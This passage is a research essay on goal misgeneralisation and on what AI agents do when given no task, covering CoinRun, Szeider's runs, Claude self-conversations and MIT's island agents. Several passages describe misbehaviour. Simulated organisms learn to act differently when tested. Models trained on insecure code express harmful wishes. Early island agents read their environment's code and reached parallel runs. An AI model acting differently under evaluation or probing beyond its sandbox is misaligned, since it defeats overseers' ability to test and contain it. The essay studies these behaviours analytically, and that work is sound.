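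Langosco and colleagues inferred the agent's goal from its behaviour, so they needed a way to tell a competent agent with the wrong goal from an incompetent one. They compared how well two types of explanation fit the record of what the agent did (*τ*). In one type, the agent is trying to maximise some reward. In the other, it is following some fixed rule with no aim. If the agent scored badly in the new conditions and the explanations with an aim fit better on average (*p*_agt(*τ*) > *p*_dev(*τ*)), they counted the failure as goal misgeneralisation. If an agent walked into a wall and stayed there, its failure would probably not count.

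Watching the agent in training would not have revealed its goal. Suppose an observer thinks the goal is equally likely to be reaching the coin or going right. The agent's behavior on every training level fits both goals equally well, so after a thousand levels she will still think them equally likely. Then she moves the coin, and the agent runs past it. If an agent trying to reach the coin would do this 5% of the time, and one trying to go right would do it 95% of the time, this one observation raises the probability that the goal is going right from 50% to 95%.

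Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels also greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level, and the agent could then handle coins placed anywhere.

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though the extra keys were useless and collecting them slowed it down. The agent seemed to pursue keys for their own sake, although they had only been useful for opening chests.

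Unlike AlphaGo's move, these experiments involve a failure to predict the goal. A designer who knew only the reward would have wrongly expected the agent to chase coins. But not every designer would have made this mistake. Langosco and colleagues moved the coin because they suspected what would happen, and another researcher had suggested the game with keys and chests two years earlier. The goals that emerged were also very simple, partly because the researchers built games in which a simple wrong goal was available. The experiments therefore don't show that wrong goals are usually so easy to understand.

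### Departing from instructions

During training, developers mostly reward a model rather than instruct it, and what it learns may differ both from what they rewarded and from the instructions in a later prompt. This complicates the view that a truly autonomous choice is an output that departs from a model's training instructions. Some people hold that view because a machine that does what nobody told it to do seems to be deciding for itself.

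Suppose a hotel uses an assistant whose developer rewarded it whenever users liked its replies. Users nearly always liked replies in their own language, so it learned to answer people in the language they write in. The hotel's system prompt tells it to answer only in French. A guest writes in English, and the assistant replies in English. It has disobeyed the prompt, but it has done what it was rewarded for in training and what it learned to do. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, failed to do what its developers had rewarded, but it disobeyed nobody, because nobody had given it instructions.

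The English reply could have several causes, and the hotel could tell them apart by varying the conditions. It might be sampling noise. If the model gives an English reply a probability of 0.1% and the assistant has a million conversations a day, about a thousand guests will get one daily, and most of them would get French if they asked again. It might be an error, such as losing the instruction in a very long conversation, which a reminder would fix. If the cause is misgeneralisation, the assistant will keep replying in fluent English however often the hotel repeats the instruction, until someone retrains it on cases where the user's language and the required language differ.

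None of these explanations requires autonomy. A die produces noise, and a thermostat makes an error when a lamp is next to it. The CoinRun agent was a network that turned the picture on the screen into a next move. It could not consider whether coins were worth collecting or decide that they weren't.

The remaining possibility is that the assistant departs from its instructions for reasons of its own. Perhaps the guest is asking how to get out of a burning building, and the assistant understands the instruction to use French and could follow it, but uses English because it cares about the guest's life, as a human receptionist would. The hotel could test this by changing only the reason. If the assistant goes back to French once it learns that the guest speaks it fluently, and does so across many situations unlike those in its training, then its behaviour depends on the reason as we would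 expect. This is evidence that the assistant acts for a reason, but not yet that it is fully autonomous, since the developer may have trained it to care about guests' lives.

Unexpected behaviour may seem to have a motive when it has none. Lehman and colleagues describe how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop copying themselves there. This happened because organisms that stopped copying during the test survived it. None of them had to want to hide from Ofria, though someone who watched only their behaviour might think they did.

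Even a departure for the system's own reasons would be a product of its training. A model's output depends on its weights (the numbers that training adjusted), its input and, where there is sampling, chance. A model uses the same weights when it disobeys as when it obeys, so disobedience is not a sign that it has escaped its training. Some models that developers trained only to write insecure code have expressed a wish to harm people, which training also produced, though no one intended it. Being shaped by training doesn't rule out autonomy, because people's choices also grow out of genes and upbringing that they did not choose.

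Comparing a machine's behavior with somebody's instructions tells us little about whether it decided for itself. A teenager who rejects everything her parents believe may be doing exactly what her friends do. To find out whether a machine has decided for itself, we would have to know how it arrived at its behavior.

### Contraception and sweeteners

The best case for the comparison comes from biology. Natural selection favoured whatever traits led our ancestors to leave more descendants. Seen as training, this process had a single criterion and ran for a very long time. Yet people use contraception and drink sweetened water that contains almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect training to leave AI with a tangle of strange drives, rely heavily on this example. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient*, a forum post by a critic, summarises their argument that evolution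 optimised us for reproduction and we don't mind wearing condoms, so training a language model may go no better.

Sweeteners work much like the coin. For our ancestors, sweetness and energy nearly always came together, so a taste for sweetness was enough to lead them to energy. Food chemists then made things that were sweet but provided little or no energy, and people kept seeking them out. Langosco and colleagues suggest that such substitutes are easier to acquire than the real target because they are often simpler and give feedback more often. A person can tell within seconds whether a fruit is sweet, but it takes decades to find out how many grandchildren she will have.

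Contraception is a stronger example, because the people who use it often know that sex evolved for reproduction. A couple who know this may still decide to have no children because they would rather travel. They understand the process that shaped them and choose not to pursue what it selected for. By the test I proposed for the hotel assistant, they have reasons of their own. If natural selection can produce creatures that do this, being a product of training doesn't rule out an AI doing the same.

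The example shows, as the CoinRun agent does on a tiny scale, that selecting a system by its results doesn't determine its drives. In *The Standard Analogy*, an imagined dialogue, one speaker asks for empirical evidence about AI, is told the story of human evolution, and objects. The objection is fair against anyone who relies on evolution alone, but since 2021 people who worry about drives that diverge from the reward have also been able to point to trained networks.

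Critics question how far the drives are likely to diverge. The post on selective breeding argues that training a model for a particular task is less like natural selection than like breeding animals. A dog breeder can see that a puppy bites and decide not to breed from it. Developers can similarly test a model in new situations, look inside it, and retrain it if they dislike what they find. Nobody tested how early humans would respond to contraception and adjusted their drives accordingly. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could hardly have made them want it, whereas language models pick up concepts such as honesty early in training, as Carlsmith notes.

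I think this is the most important difference between the two processes, but it helps only with situations that developers think to test. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels made a large difference in CoinRun, but someone first had to realise that the coin's position mattered. Developers of an agent that chooses its own activities would similarly have to guess which things that always occurred together in training will occur separately in its free time.

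Other critics deny that humans departed from the criterion at all. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that human intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's own measure. There are about eight billion of us. This is a good answer to the claim that a divergence in drives must soon ruin performance on the original criterion. But the question here is what creatures will do with their time, and a designer who expected humans to devote themselves to having descendants would have been badly wrong about that, however large the population grew.

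*The Evolution Argument Sucks* disputes what "fitness" means. If it meant making as many copies of one's DNA as possible, animals could easily raise their fitness by duplicating their genome a few extra times in every cell. They don't, and the post concludes that selection favours the spread of traits, whatever molecules encode them. How far humans have strayed from maximising fitness therefore depends on how fitness is defined. That weakens claims about the exact size of the gap, but on any plausible reading of fitness, a couple who avoid having children so they can travel are not trying to maximise it.

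The example gives less support to the idea that an AI's goals would be inconceivable. Condoms were a new means to old ends, such as pleasure, comfort and looking after the children one already has. An observer who had studied the drives of early humans, rather than the criterion that selected those drives, would have had a reasonable chance of predicting that people would want sex without pregnancy, but very little chance of predicting latex condoms.

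### What would show a new end

Most of the surprises so far have been new ways of reaching a fixed goal. AlphaGo found a new way to win, Sims's creatures found a new way to be fast, and AlphaZero moved a bishop by an indirect route on the way to an ordinary victory. The CoinRun agent and the key collector came closest to having new goals, but those goals came from the training levels, and researchers had predicted them.

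To show that a system has a goal nobody anticipated, one must first rule out that it is only a means to the goal the system was given. Suppose a chess program keeps its pawns in a symmetrical pattern. Its designers would be wise to check whether the pattern helps it win, as AlphaGo's unexpected move 37 did. But if the program repeatedly passes up certain wins to preserve the pattern, even in positions it has never met, then winning can't be the explanation. An agent's willingness to give something up for a thing is fair evidence that it pursues that thing for its own sake. The key collector meets this standard because it accepted a delay to gather useless keys.

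The designers would then have to check the training for anything that correlated with the reward. If symmetrical pawns happened to be common in the games the program won, the pattern has the same explanation as running right. The designers would also need a list, written before the program played, of the goals they had thought possible. An unexpected goal is harder to find in a program rewarded only for winning than in an agent with no task, because training tends to remove any habit that makes the program lose games.

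If the end remains after all this and still makes no sense to anyone, researchers could use lessons like the grandmasters' to test whether people can understand it. They could show people a few dozen cases in which the agent gave something up for that end, then ask them to predict what it would do in new ones. If their predictions improved, they would be starting to understand the end, even if they had no name for it. If very able people made no progress after months of lessons, the end might be beyond us, although bad teaching would produce the same result.

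## Experiments in which models are told to do what they want

Before language models, researchers who wanted an agent to act without a task still had to reward it for something, because it learned from reward. Some rewarded curiosity. In a 2018 study of game-playing agents, Yuri Burda and colleagues rewarded an agent when it predicted poorly what it would see next, which taught it to look for the unfamiliar. The designers had still chosen the agent's goal and could foresee some of the results. For example, static on a television never becomes predictable, so an agent rewarded for surprise might watch it indefinitely.

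A trained language model needs no further reward to keep acting, since it will continue almost any text. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, add that it can state whole goals in ordinary language, whereas curiosity rewards apply only to single actions. Researchers can therefore tell a trained model that it has no task and see what it does.

### Eighteen runs without a task

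Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, published such an experiment in September 2025. He ran each of six models three times, for ten cycles a run. His program started each new cycle as soon as the agent finished the last one, whereas an ordinary agent stops when it has finished its task. The agent had a memory that worked like a set of labelled files, which it could write, read, list, search and delete. The program also compared the agent's reflections in each cycle with its earlier ones and sent it an alert when they were very similar, which rarely happened within ten cycles.

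Besides the line about having no task, the system prompt told the agent that it existed in cycles, that its closing note was private, and that "all activity must originate from you". It also warned the agent not to mistake website content for its instructions, although the agent had no web access.

Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project and worked through it. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking. In the other seven, it philosophised about its own nature.

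| Model | Run A | Run B | Run C | Average messages to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Project | Project | Project | 2.3 |
| o3 | Project | Project | Project | 0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Own nature | Own nature | Own nature | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Own nature | Self-experiment | Self-experiment | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Own nature | Self-experiment | Own nature | 5.3 |
| Grok 4 | Own nature | Self-experiment | Project | 2.0 |

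For example, one o3 agent worked on simulated ant colonies, which programmers have long used to find short routes. Each ant leaves a trace of "pheromone" on a good route, which attracts later ants. In its third to fifth cycles, the agent proposed adding a negative pheromone to mark routes that ants should avoid. It wrote out the algorithm, worked out when the ants would settle on one of two routes and when they would keep switching, and planned a test in a simulated grid. In the last cycle it found four bugs in its own code. Szeider calls the algorithm novel, but the agent could not look up whether anyone had already published the idea.

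The Gemini agent that tried to predict its own first action began by choosing emergence as its topic, meaning the way complex behaviour can arise from simple rules. It decided that its own abilities were an example, then asked whether such behaviour must be unpredictable even to the system that produces it. After its prediction failed, it predicted only that it would next use its memory rather than send a message.

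That second prediction was much safer. By Szeider's averages, a Gemini agent used its memory 32 times and sent 5.3 messages per run, so about 86% of its tool uses fell into the category it had chosen. First actions may not follow the average, but the agent could have expected to be right most of the time without understanding itself. Its one failure is also weak evidence about how well models predict themselves, which other researchers have measured over many more trials.

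One of the Opus agents took up topics that a first-year philosophy student might cover in roughly the same order. In the first cycle it wrote about its own nature, describing itself as both the experiment and the experimenter. It considered the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank, and decided that its identity was more like a jazz improvisation than a ship. It later applied chaos theory to itself, suggesting that "we feel free because we're too complex to predict ourselves". By the end it was writing about how a finite life gives meaning to choices.

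### How much it helps to know the model

Szeider says some models adopted a single pattern "deterministically". He does not calculate how much knowing which model it is would help a forecaster, but his counts are enough to calculate it.

If each pattern has probability *p*, the uncertainty in bits is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. For a run picked at random, the probabilities are 7/18, 4/18 and 7/18, which gives about 1.54 bits, close to the maximum for three patterns (log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits). Once the forecaster knows the model, no uncertainty remains for GPT-5, o3 or Opus, because each model's runs were all alike. Sonnet and Gemini each split two to one, which leaves 0.92 bits, and Grok's three different patterns leave 1.58. The average over the six models is about 0.57 bits.

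Without knowing the model, someone could guess at most 7 of the 18 runs correctly by always naming the same pattern, while knowing the model could raise that to 14.

These figures overstate how well a forecaster would do, because they test the predictions on the same 18 runs used to learn each model's habits. Three runs per model are also too few to show the full range of its behavior. If the 18 labels were shuffled at random among the models, so that the model made no difference, knowing the model would still seem to cut the uncertainty from 1.54 bits to about 1.00 on average. A gain of about 0.55 bits would therefore appear by chance, compared with 0.97 bits in the real data.

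Even so, the models probably do differ. Three or more of the six would show a single pattern in only about 1% of such shuffles. But three matching runs are too few to justify the word "deterministically". If GPT-5 set itself a project only 70% of the time, it would still do so in all three runs about a third of the time.

The labels behind this calculation are also open to dispute. Szeider drew the patterns from the same runs he was labeling, so he was bound to find them there, and he doesn't mention a second reader checking the labels. Several runs could have gone into another group. He counts Grok's framework for simulating emotions as a project but says that it had philosophical undertones. One Opus agent that he counts as a philosopher ran experiments on forgetting, and a Gemini agent in the same group designed a "Generative Hypertext Engine". Moving two or three runs to another group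 would change the entropy noticeably.

### How free the agents were

The low temperatures in Szeider's experiment make repetition more likely. Suppose a model would begin its first plan with "build" 60% of the time and "reflect" 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.2, the program raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales them to add up to 1, so the model begins with "build" 88% of the time. A model that usually makes the same choice in this experiment might therefore split almost evenly between two choices at a temperature of 1. Low temperature can't fully explain the repetition, though, because Grok ran at a temperature of zero and was the least consistent of the six models.

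All the agents received the same system prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain why GPT-5 built things while Opus philosophised. It may explain what they had in common. The prompt described the agents as existing in cycles and writing notes to their future selves, and a person who woke up in an empty room and read that about herself would probably wonder what she was. The agents also had little to examine besides themselves, whereas the agents on the digital island could stack blocks.

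The operator's replies differed between runs and sometimes changed a run's direction. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator said the experiment was meant to show "what emerges" when an agent is free to investigate. The agent then chose emergence as its topic. It began to apply the idea to itself after the operator gave examples of emergence and mentioned the controversy over whether AI shows it. The Opus agent dropped a comparison with Gödel's theorems after the operator challenged it. It closed with thoughts about finite lives after the operator remarked that their conversation was not an infinite game, "since I'm mortal".

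Steering of this kind can't explain the o3 runs, in which the agents sent fewer than one message on average. Sonnet, Opus and Gemini used the message tool most, and they also produced nearly all the runs about the self. Perhaps conversation with a human drew their attention to themselves, or models inclined to think about themselves also tend to talk about it. Having the operator give the same answer to every message would help to separate these explanations.

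No agent asked for more abilities, complained about its tools or tried to continue after its session. This is relevant to Bostrom's argument that an agent with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gather resources. The agents had few means of doing either, but they could easily have asked the operator. They may have had no lasting goal, or only goals they could achieve in ten cycles, or they may have learned in training not to ask. So we can infer little from this result about what a more capable agent with a definite goal would do.

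### What the agents' explanations are worth

The experiment shows what the agents did more clearly than why they did it. Many of them offered explanations. The Gemini agent, for example, said it had felt drawn to re-read its self-description. Szeider tested one kind of self-report by changing the model behind each agent after the tenth cycle, then asking the agent to rate its experience from 1 (none at all) to 10 (as rich as a human's). The new model was given the old one's history, so it was judging another model's text as if it were its own. Given the Opus histories, GPT-5 gave an average rating of 1.3 and Gemini gave 8.7.

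*What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2026) describes a follow-up in which agents had to submit data that would pass a check. The task was impossible because the program rejected every submission with a new requirement. At each step, the agents rated how unpleasant they found it on a scale from 1 to 7. Some could use a tool described as restoring their "equilibrium", which only returned a reassuring sentence. Their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points after they used it, while a tool that reported a neutral status had little effect.

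Szeider points out that the reassuring sentence might have changed a real state in the model, as a placebo can in a person. Either way, the ratings did not reflect how the task was going. An agent's account of its reasons may be equally sensitive to wording, so it is poor evidence about its goal.

### An agent that set itself beginners' exercises

Nachkov and colleagues built a different kind of self-directed agent from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They let it read and write files and run code, and told it to propose its own task if no user gave it one. Left alone over several runs, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker, and several programs for recognising square and perfect numbers.

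Nachkov and colleagues think the agent chose these tasks because they are common in its training data. Anyone who has taken a beginners' programming course could have written a similar list. An agent that can already write a prime-number checker learns nothing by writing one, so the choice is more like what we would expect from a model continuing familiar text than from an agent trying to improve.

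Some of the repetition came from gaps in the agent's records. The agent started each run with no record of the previous one except what it had written to a file. It sometimes forgot to note that it had finished a task, or noted the answer but not the question, and then set itself the same task again. An observer might have thought the agent was devoted to square numbers, when it was repeating those tasks because it had no record of having done them. When Nachkov and colleagues encouraged it to record each task together with its actions and the outcome, it produced more varied tasks.

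The wording of the prompt also mattered a great deal. The agent didn't explore its own directory unless the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often read the same files repeatedly. When a user asked for something more novel, it adjusted its next task but didn't store the advice and soon lost it. It could answer questions about "the agent" in the files it read but didn't connect that code with itself. So the fascination with the self in many of Szeider's runs does not appear in every language model with free time. However, this was a qualitative study of one small model, while Szeider used some of the largest available in 2025.

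Training for tasks may make models worse at finding things to do. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents received no specific task and explored an environment to gather as much useful information as they could. The researchers counted how many of the important places, objects and states each agent found. Qwen3-4B found 28.5% of them on average, but only 18.8% after further training that rewarded it for completing tasks. The researchers set the goal of gathering information, so the experiment measures how well the models explored rather than whether they would choose to explore.

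### Two copies of Claude in conversation

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a report published with the models in May 2025, describes connecting two copies of Claude Opus 4 and letting them talk. The prompts contained little more than "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, they quickly began discussing consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other at length. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emojis or nearly empty messages. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per transcript. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emojis.

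Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state, meaning a state that conversations tend to move towards from many starting points. It said the state was unexpected and had arisen without intentional training. People outside the company had seen it earlier, and the system card cites examples they had posted online.

In *Claude Finds God*, an interview in the magazine *Asterisk*, two of the researchers, Bowman and Fish, discuss how surprised they were. They had seen such transcripts on the internet but assumed that somebody had steered the models there. Fish had designed his own experiment to lead the models as little as possible, and got the same result in conversation after conversation. Though he wasn't surprised that two copies of a model went to some extreme, he was surprised that it was nearly always this one, and said, "I would not have guessed that." Bowman had tried to produce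 the darker, prophetic material he had seen in other people's transcripts, and got almost none of it.

Bowman finds it plausible, as the writer Scott Alexander suggested, that training gives Claude a slight tendency to make conversations warmer and more open-hearted, and that two copies amplify it in each other. If every message were just 10% more effusive than the one before, the thirtieth would be about 16 times as effusive as the first. This would explain why the conversations become extreme but, as one of the interviewers pointed out, not why they then wind down into silence. Bowman and Fish did not know why, and could not say which part of the training was responsible.

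The copies may have fallen silent because they had run out of things to say and could not leave. When Anthropic let them end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they usually stopped before the mantras began. Claude's interest in consciousness therefore looks like a fairly good example of self-chosen activity, and a better one than its use of emoji. However, the state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests in which Claude had a specific task or role, so it does not arise only in aimless conversations that Claude cannot leave.

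People have written about universal oneness for thousands of years, and on the persona account a model can draw on all of that writing. Someone who knew how Anthropic trained Claude might have predicted warmth and philosophical curiosity. But the people who knew the training best did not predict that Claude would move from philosophy to gratitude to silence, even though this was among the most regular things it did.

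### Choosing from a list of tasks

Anthropic also measures preferences by offering Claude two tasks and telling it to complete whichever it prefers. After many such choices, the researchers give each task an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. The tasks for Opus 4 included "Do anything you like" and "Do nothing". Opus 4 preferred free choice to ordinary instructions. It rated 87.2% of harmful tasks below doing nothing, compared with 7.9% of tasks with a positive impact. Its favourites included writing a monologue for a time traveller and inventing a whimsical deep-sea creature.

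Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports the same kind of test on 3,640 tasks. Opus 5 unusually liked tasks with tight constraints. It gave much higher ratings than earlier models did to composing a puzzle whose answer is the puzzle itself, and to writing a history of physics in which Newton's *Principia* never existed. Sonnet 5 preferred practical emergencies, such as fixing a program before a deadline. Mythos 5 liked inventing worlds and languages, while Opus 4.8 liked debugging and rigorous mathematics.

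The models agreed much more closely about what to avoid. At least 80% of the 50 tasks that Opus 5 most disliked were in the bottom tenth for every other model in the comparison. These were mostly sabotage, harassment, hate propaganda and surveillance. Anthropic could have predicted these dislikes because it trains Claude to refuse such tasks. It would have had more trouble predicting the self-answering puzzles.

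A choice between two tasks shows which of the researchers' ideas a model prefers, but not whether the model would have thought of any of them itself. When Opus 4 chose "Do anything you like" over an assignment, it still had to decide what to do. But the method can detect a preference that an open-ended run would miss because the model always does something it likes slightly more. Claude could like constructing languages, for example, and never do it in conversation with a copy of itself if philosophy came up first every time.

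### Whether the habits carry over to the next model

Once people have observed a habit, they can use it to make forecasts. Anthropic published its observations of Opus 4 about four months before Szeider's study came out. A reader of the system card could have predicted that Szeider's agents on Opus 4.1 would turn to the subject of their own nature, and would have been right all three times. This is better evidence of predictability than the entropy calculation, because the observations came before the test and from a different set-up.

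The same reader would have predicted later models less well. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of a set of notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, summarises 200 conversations for each of several models. It reports that consciousness was the main topic in about 72% of the conversations between copies of Sonnet 4 and about 35% of those between copies of Opus 4. The Opus 4 figure is much lower than the one in the 2025 system card, perhaps because it counts only the main topic of each conversation. About half of the Haiku 4.5 conversations were mainly about the conversation itself, and about 46% of the Opus 4.6 conversations concerned performativity, roughly the worry that one is putting on an act.

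Uncertainty was the most common main topic when copies of Mythos Preview talked to each other, accounting for half of their conversations. *Section 7*, another page of the same notes, says that 55% of the conversations ended in coherent loops of the copies commenting on the conversation, rather than in bliss or a collapse into emoji. Someone could perhaps have guessed this from the model's behavior elsewhere, since two copies that often qualify their statements would give each other much to qualify. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview said it was highly uncertain about its own moral status in all of its interviews about its circumstances, and that it often spent most of a summary qualifying what it had said.

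Task preferences also changed between models. According to *Task Preferences*, Mythos Preview was the first Claude model with a statistically significant preference for tasks that gave it more agency, and its preferences correlated with difficulty more strongly than those of any other model tested. Opus 5 later showed no clear preference for the hardest versions of tasks over the easiest. Its overall ranking of tasks was still similar to those of the related models Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, with rank agreements of 0.88 and 0.78 respectively (1 means an identical order).

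Much of this regularity seems to come from post-training. When Anthropic interviewed versions of Opus 5 from different stages of training, the pretrained model gave much more varied answers, some of them incoherent. Most of the finished model's views had settled early in post-training and changed little after that. If a model's habits when left alone settle in the same way, a developer could start checking for them months before release by leaving an early version alone for a few hundred conversations. The developer would have to repeat the test for each new model and under more than one set of conditions. If Anthropic had tested Opus 4 only with the option to leave, it would have seen only two copies discussing consciousness, thanking each other and saying goodbye.

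## Agents left on a simulated island

Cloos and colleagues at MIT gave their agents a world to act on, which Szeider's agents lacked. They gave each of 13 agents a body and left it for thirty hours on its own copy of a simulated island, with a few objects to move.

### How the experiment worked

The island is a simulated landscape of flat-topped platforms surrounded by ocean, with twelve cubes, a heavy rock and a ring. The tallest platform, the Spire, is too high to reach by jumping from the platform beside it. Each agent, named Eko, was a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, running on Claude Opus 4.7. It could move to a place, stop, jump, pick something up, put it down or throw it. It received a text list of every object's position, size, shape and colour, but no pictures.

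Every hour, the researchers' program returned the objects to their starting places and cleared the conversation the model was working from. It kept only the agent's folder of text files and programs, so the agent began each session by reading what it had left there in earlier ones. One file was for recording events and another for knowledge and techniques.

The researchers gave the agents no task or score. Each session opened with "Begin", and whenever the agent stopped, it received an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wanted. But they gave the agents a character in a file named SOUL.md, which described Eko as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring and learning. The file also encouraged strong opinions and permitted swearing.

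The researchers made some of these arrangements in response to earlier trials. After a few hours without a reset, agents became less active and often fell into idling loops. Before the researchers sealed them off from the rest of the computer, some agents read the program that defined their world, and some came across parallel runs and started interacting with them. Agents also worked out from nearby folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. The main runs therefore show what Claude does with its time in a fairly small environment, after the researchers had blocked some of the things it did when it had more access. Cloos and colleagues correctly conclude that the agents did not simply wait, but the agents repeatedly received an automatic request not to stop, and the researchers reset them every hour partly to keep them active.

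### Thirty hours with agent 9

In its first hour, agent 9 decided to climb the Spire and failed. It had recorded as a fact in its notes that the rock could not be placed, but when it tried again at a greater height in the second hour, the rock stayed in place. It set the rock on a neighbouring platform, put two cubes on top, climbed the pile and jumped onto the Spire.

In the third hour, the agent found that throwing the rock hard enough produced new cubes. The researchers had built this in to see whether agents would discover it. The agent spent most of the fourth hour spelling "EKO" on the ground with 31 of the new cubes. In the fifth, it threw the ring too hard, lost it in the ocean and built a heart out of blocks as a memorial.

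The next reset brought the ring back, and in the tenth hour the agent laid it on a platform as a basketball hoop. An hour later it set up ten cubes as pins and bowled the rock at them. It also tried to wear the ring, but the simulator doesn't let an agent put an object where it is standing. So the agent left the ring at the spot where agents return after falling off the island, walked off the edge and reappeared inside the ring.

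From the fifteenth hour, agent 9 laid out a different pattern every hour, including a sundial, a star and a hexagram, and later Orion, Cassiopeia and the Southern Cross. After building a spiral galaxy, it wrote that it was resting and answered the automatic messages with single full stops. By then it had become easier to predict. Someone who had watched hours 15 to 20 could have forecast another pattern for hour 21 with some confidence, but would probably not have guessed which one.

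### What recurred and what diverged

The other 12 agents began with the same island and files. Most of them climbed, stacked, threw and drew, but in very different proportions and at different times. Eight of the 13 agents reached the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Three got there by piling up a column of cubes, and five used the rock as a step. Only four agents built a tower ten or more cubes high.

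Many of the projects belonged to a single agent. Agent 13 tried to put a cube on each of the island's eleven platforms in one session, which it called the "Grand Slam". Agent 1 surrounded a monument with eight cubes and hopped around the circle from cube to cube without touching the ground. According to Infobae's *Una IA construyó templos y rituales propios tras pasar 30 horas sola* (2026), agent 2 built a temple with an obelisk and an altar. When it accidentally fell into the ocean and reappeared in the middle of the island, it interpreted the fall as the end of a pilgrimage to the temple. Agent 3 built a version of Stonehenge. Later, when its tower collapsed, it arranged three of the fallen blocks and named the result "Hubris".

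Agent 12 drew about one figure an hour and never stepped onto a raised platform. At the start of a session, it would look through the list of things it had already made, choose a shape that was missing and build it. Its figures included an anchor, a butterfly, an hourglass and a sailboat, and it wrote a program to lay out a Christmas tree.

Agent 12 spent its free time drawing rather than climbing, while other agents jumped onto platforms all the time. At least part of this difference probably came from a bad measurement rather than a different taste. Agent 12 had recorded as "verified" that a jump lifted it about two centimetres, and it had advised its future selves that climbing was "a dead end". Someone who watched only the recordings, without reading these notes, might conclude that it preferred drawing. The researchers could test whether the false note caused the difference by erasing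 it and seeing whether the agent started climbing when left alone again.

No designer could have predicted this agent's mistake before the run, but after the agent wrote the advice down, anyone who read the file could have predicted that it would stay on the ground.

### How much of this the designers wrote

The obvious explanation for this activity is the curiosity file. When researchers describe an agent as curious and easily bored, and it then explores and keeps changing what it does, it is arguably playing a role they gave it. For this reason, UNN's news report *AI agents were left alone without any tasks* attributes much of the agents' humanlike behaviour to the set-up.

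Cloos and colleagues tested the explanation by running five more Opus agents without the file. In their addition to the system prompt, they no longer told each agent that it was a being called Eko, only where its folder was, that the folder would persist, and how to reach the world. Over thirty hours, they saw no clear difference in the range of activities the agents took up.

The runs on other models also suggest that the file was not the main cause. Five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the full prompt and the curiosity file, but took up a much narrower range of activities. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported laying a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or working on their files than the Opus agents did.

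So the curiosity file was apparently neither necessary nor sufficient for a wide range of activities. The range most likely came from something in how Anthropic trained Claude. If so, Anthropic was better placed than the MIT team to predict what the agents would do. The comparison is imperfect, though, because GPT-5.5 and Kimi ran inside their own makers' programming assistants, Codex and Kimi Code, which may account for some of the difference.

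Five runs are also too few to rule out a moderate effect of the file. Suppose that 60% of Opus agents take up some activity whether or not they have the file. In a group of five agents without it, at most one would take up the activity about 9% of the time. The researchers also compared only which activities the agents recorded at some point in thirty hours, so they could have missed a difference in time spent. An agent without the file might do everything on the list but spend half as long on it.

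Even in these five runs, the agents started with the researchers' instructions for the memory files. Those for the knowledge file suggested labelling each belief as verified or as a hypothesis, noting what would confirm or refute a hypothesis, and deleting it if it proved false. Infobae reports that Antonio Norelli, one of the lead authors, told reporters that Eko has quite a scientific attitude. Some of that attitude was in the instructions, and a run with blank memory files would show how much remains without them.

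The researchers also ran 13 agents on each of two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, for ten hours. Claude Opus 5 then identified episodes that looked like play and scored them without being told which model had produced them. Total scores rose from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus 4.7, which scored about five times as high as Haiku. But an agent's total adds up the scores of all its episodes, so an agent that gets more done in ten hours can score higher without being more inclined to play. Still, the result suggests that a designer who predicted a new model's free-time activity from a smaller model's would underestimate how much it would do.

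### What the agents learned

After the thirty hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the agents four tasks, with an hour for each. They gave the same tasks to 13 new agents whose memory files contained only the original instructions.

One task was to build as many five-cube towers as possible. The island starts with enough cubes for two, so building more requires making new cubes with the rock. Eight of the 13 experienced agents built more than two towers, compared with two of the 13 fresh ones. A gap at least this large would arise about 4% of the time if experience made no difference (Fisher's exact test). The experienced agents also got an average of 10.3 objects onto the Spire, compared with 3.5 for the fresh agents. Ten of the experienced agents threw a block onto the Spire without climbing, compared with fewer than half of the fresh ones.

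Experienced and fresh agents did about equally well overall on the remaining task, building the tallest possible tower, but two experienced agents stacked only four cubes each, fewer than any fresh agent.

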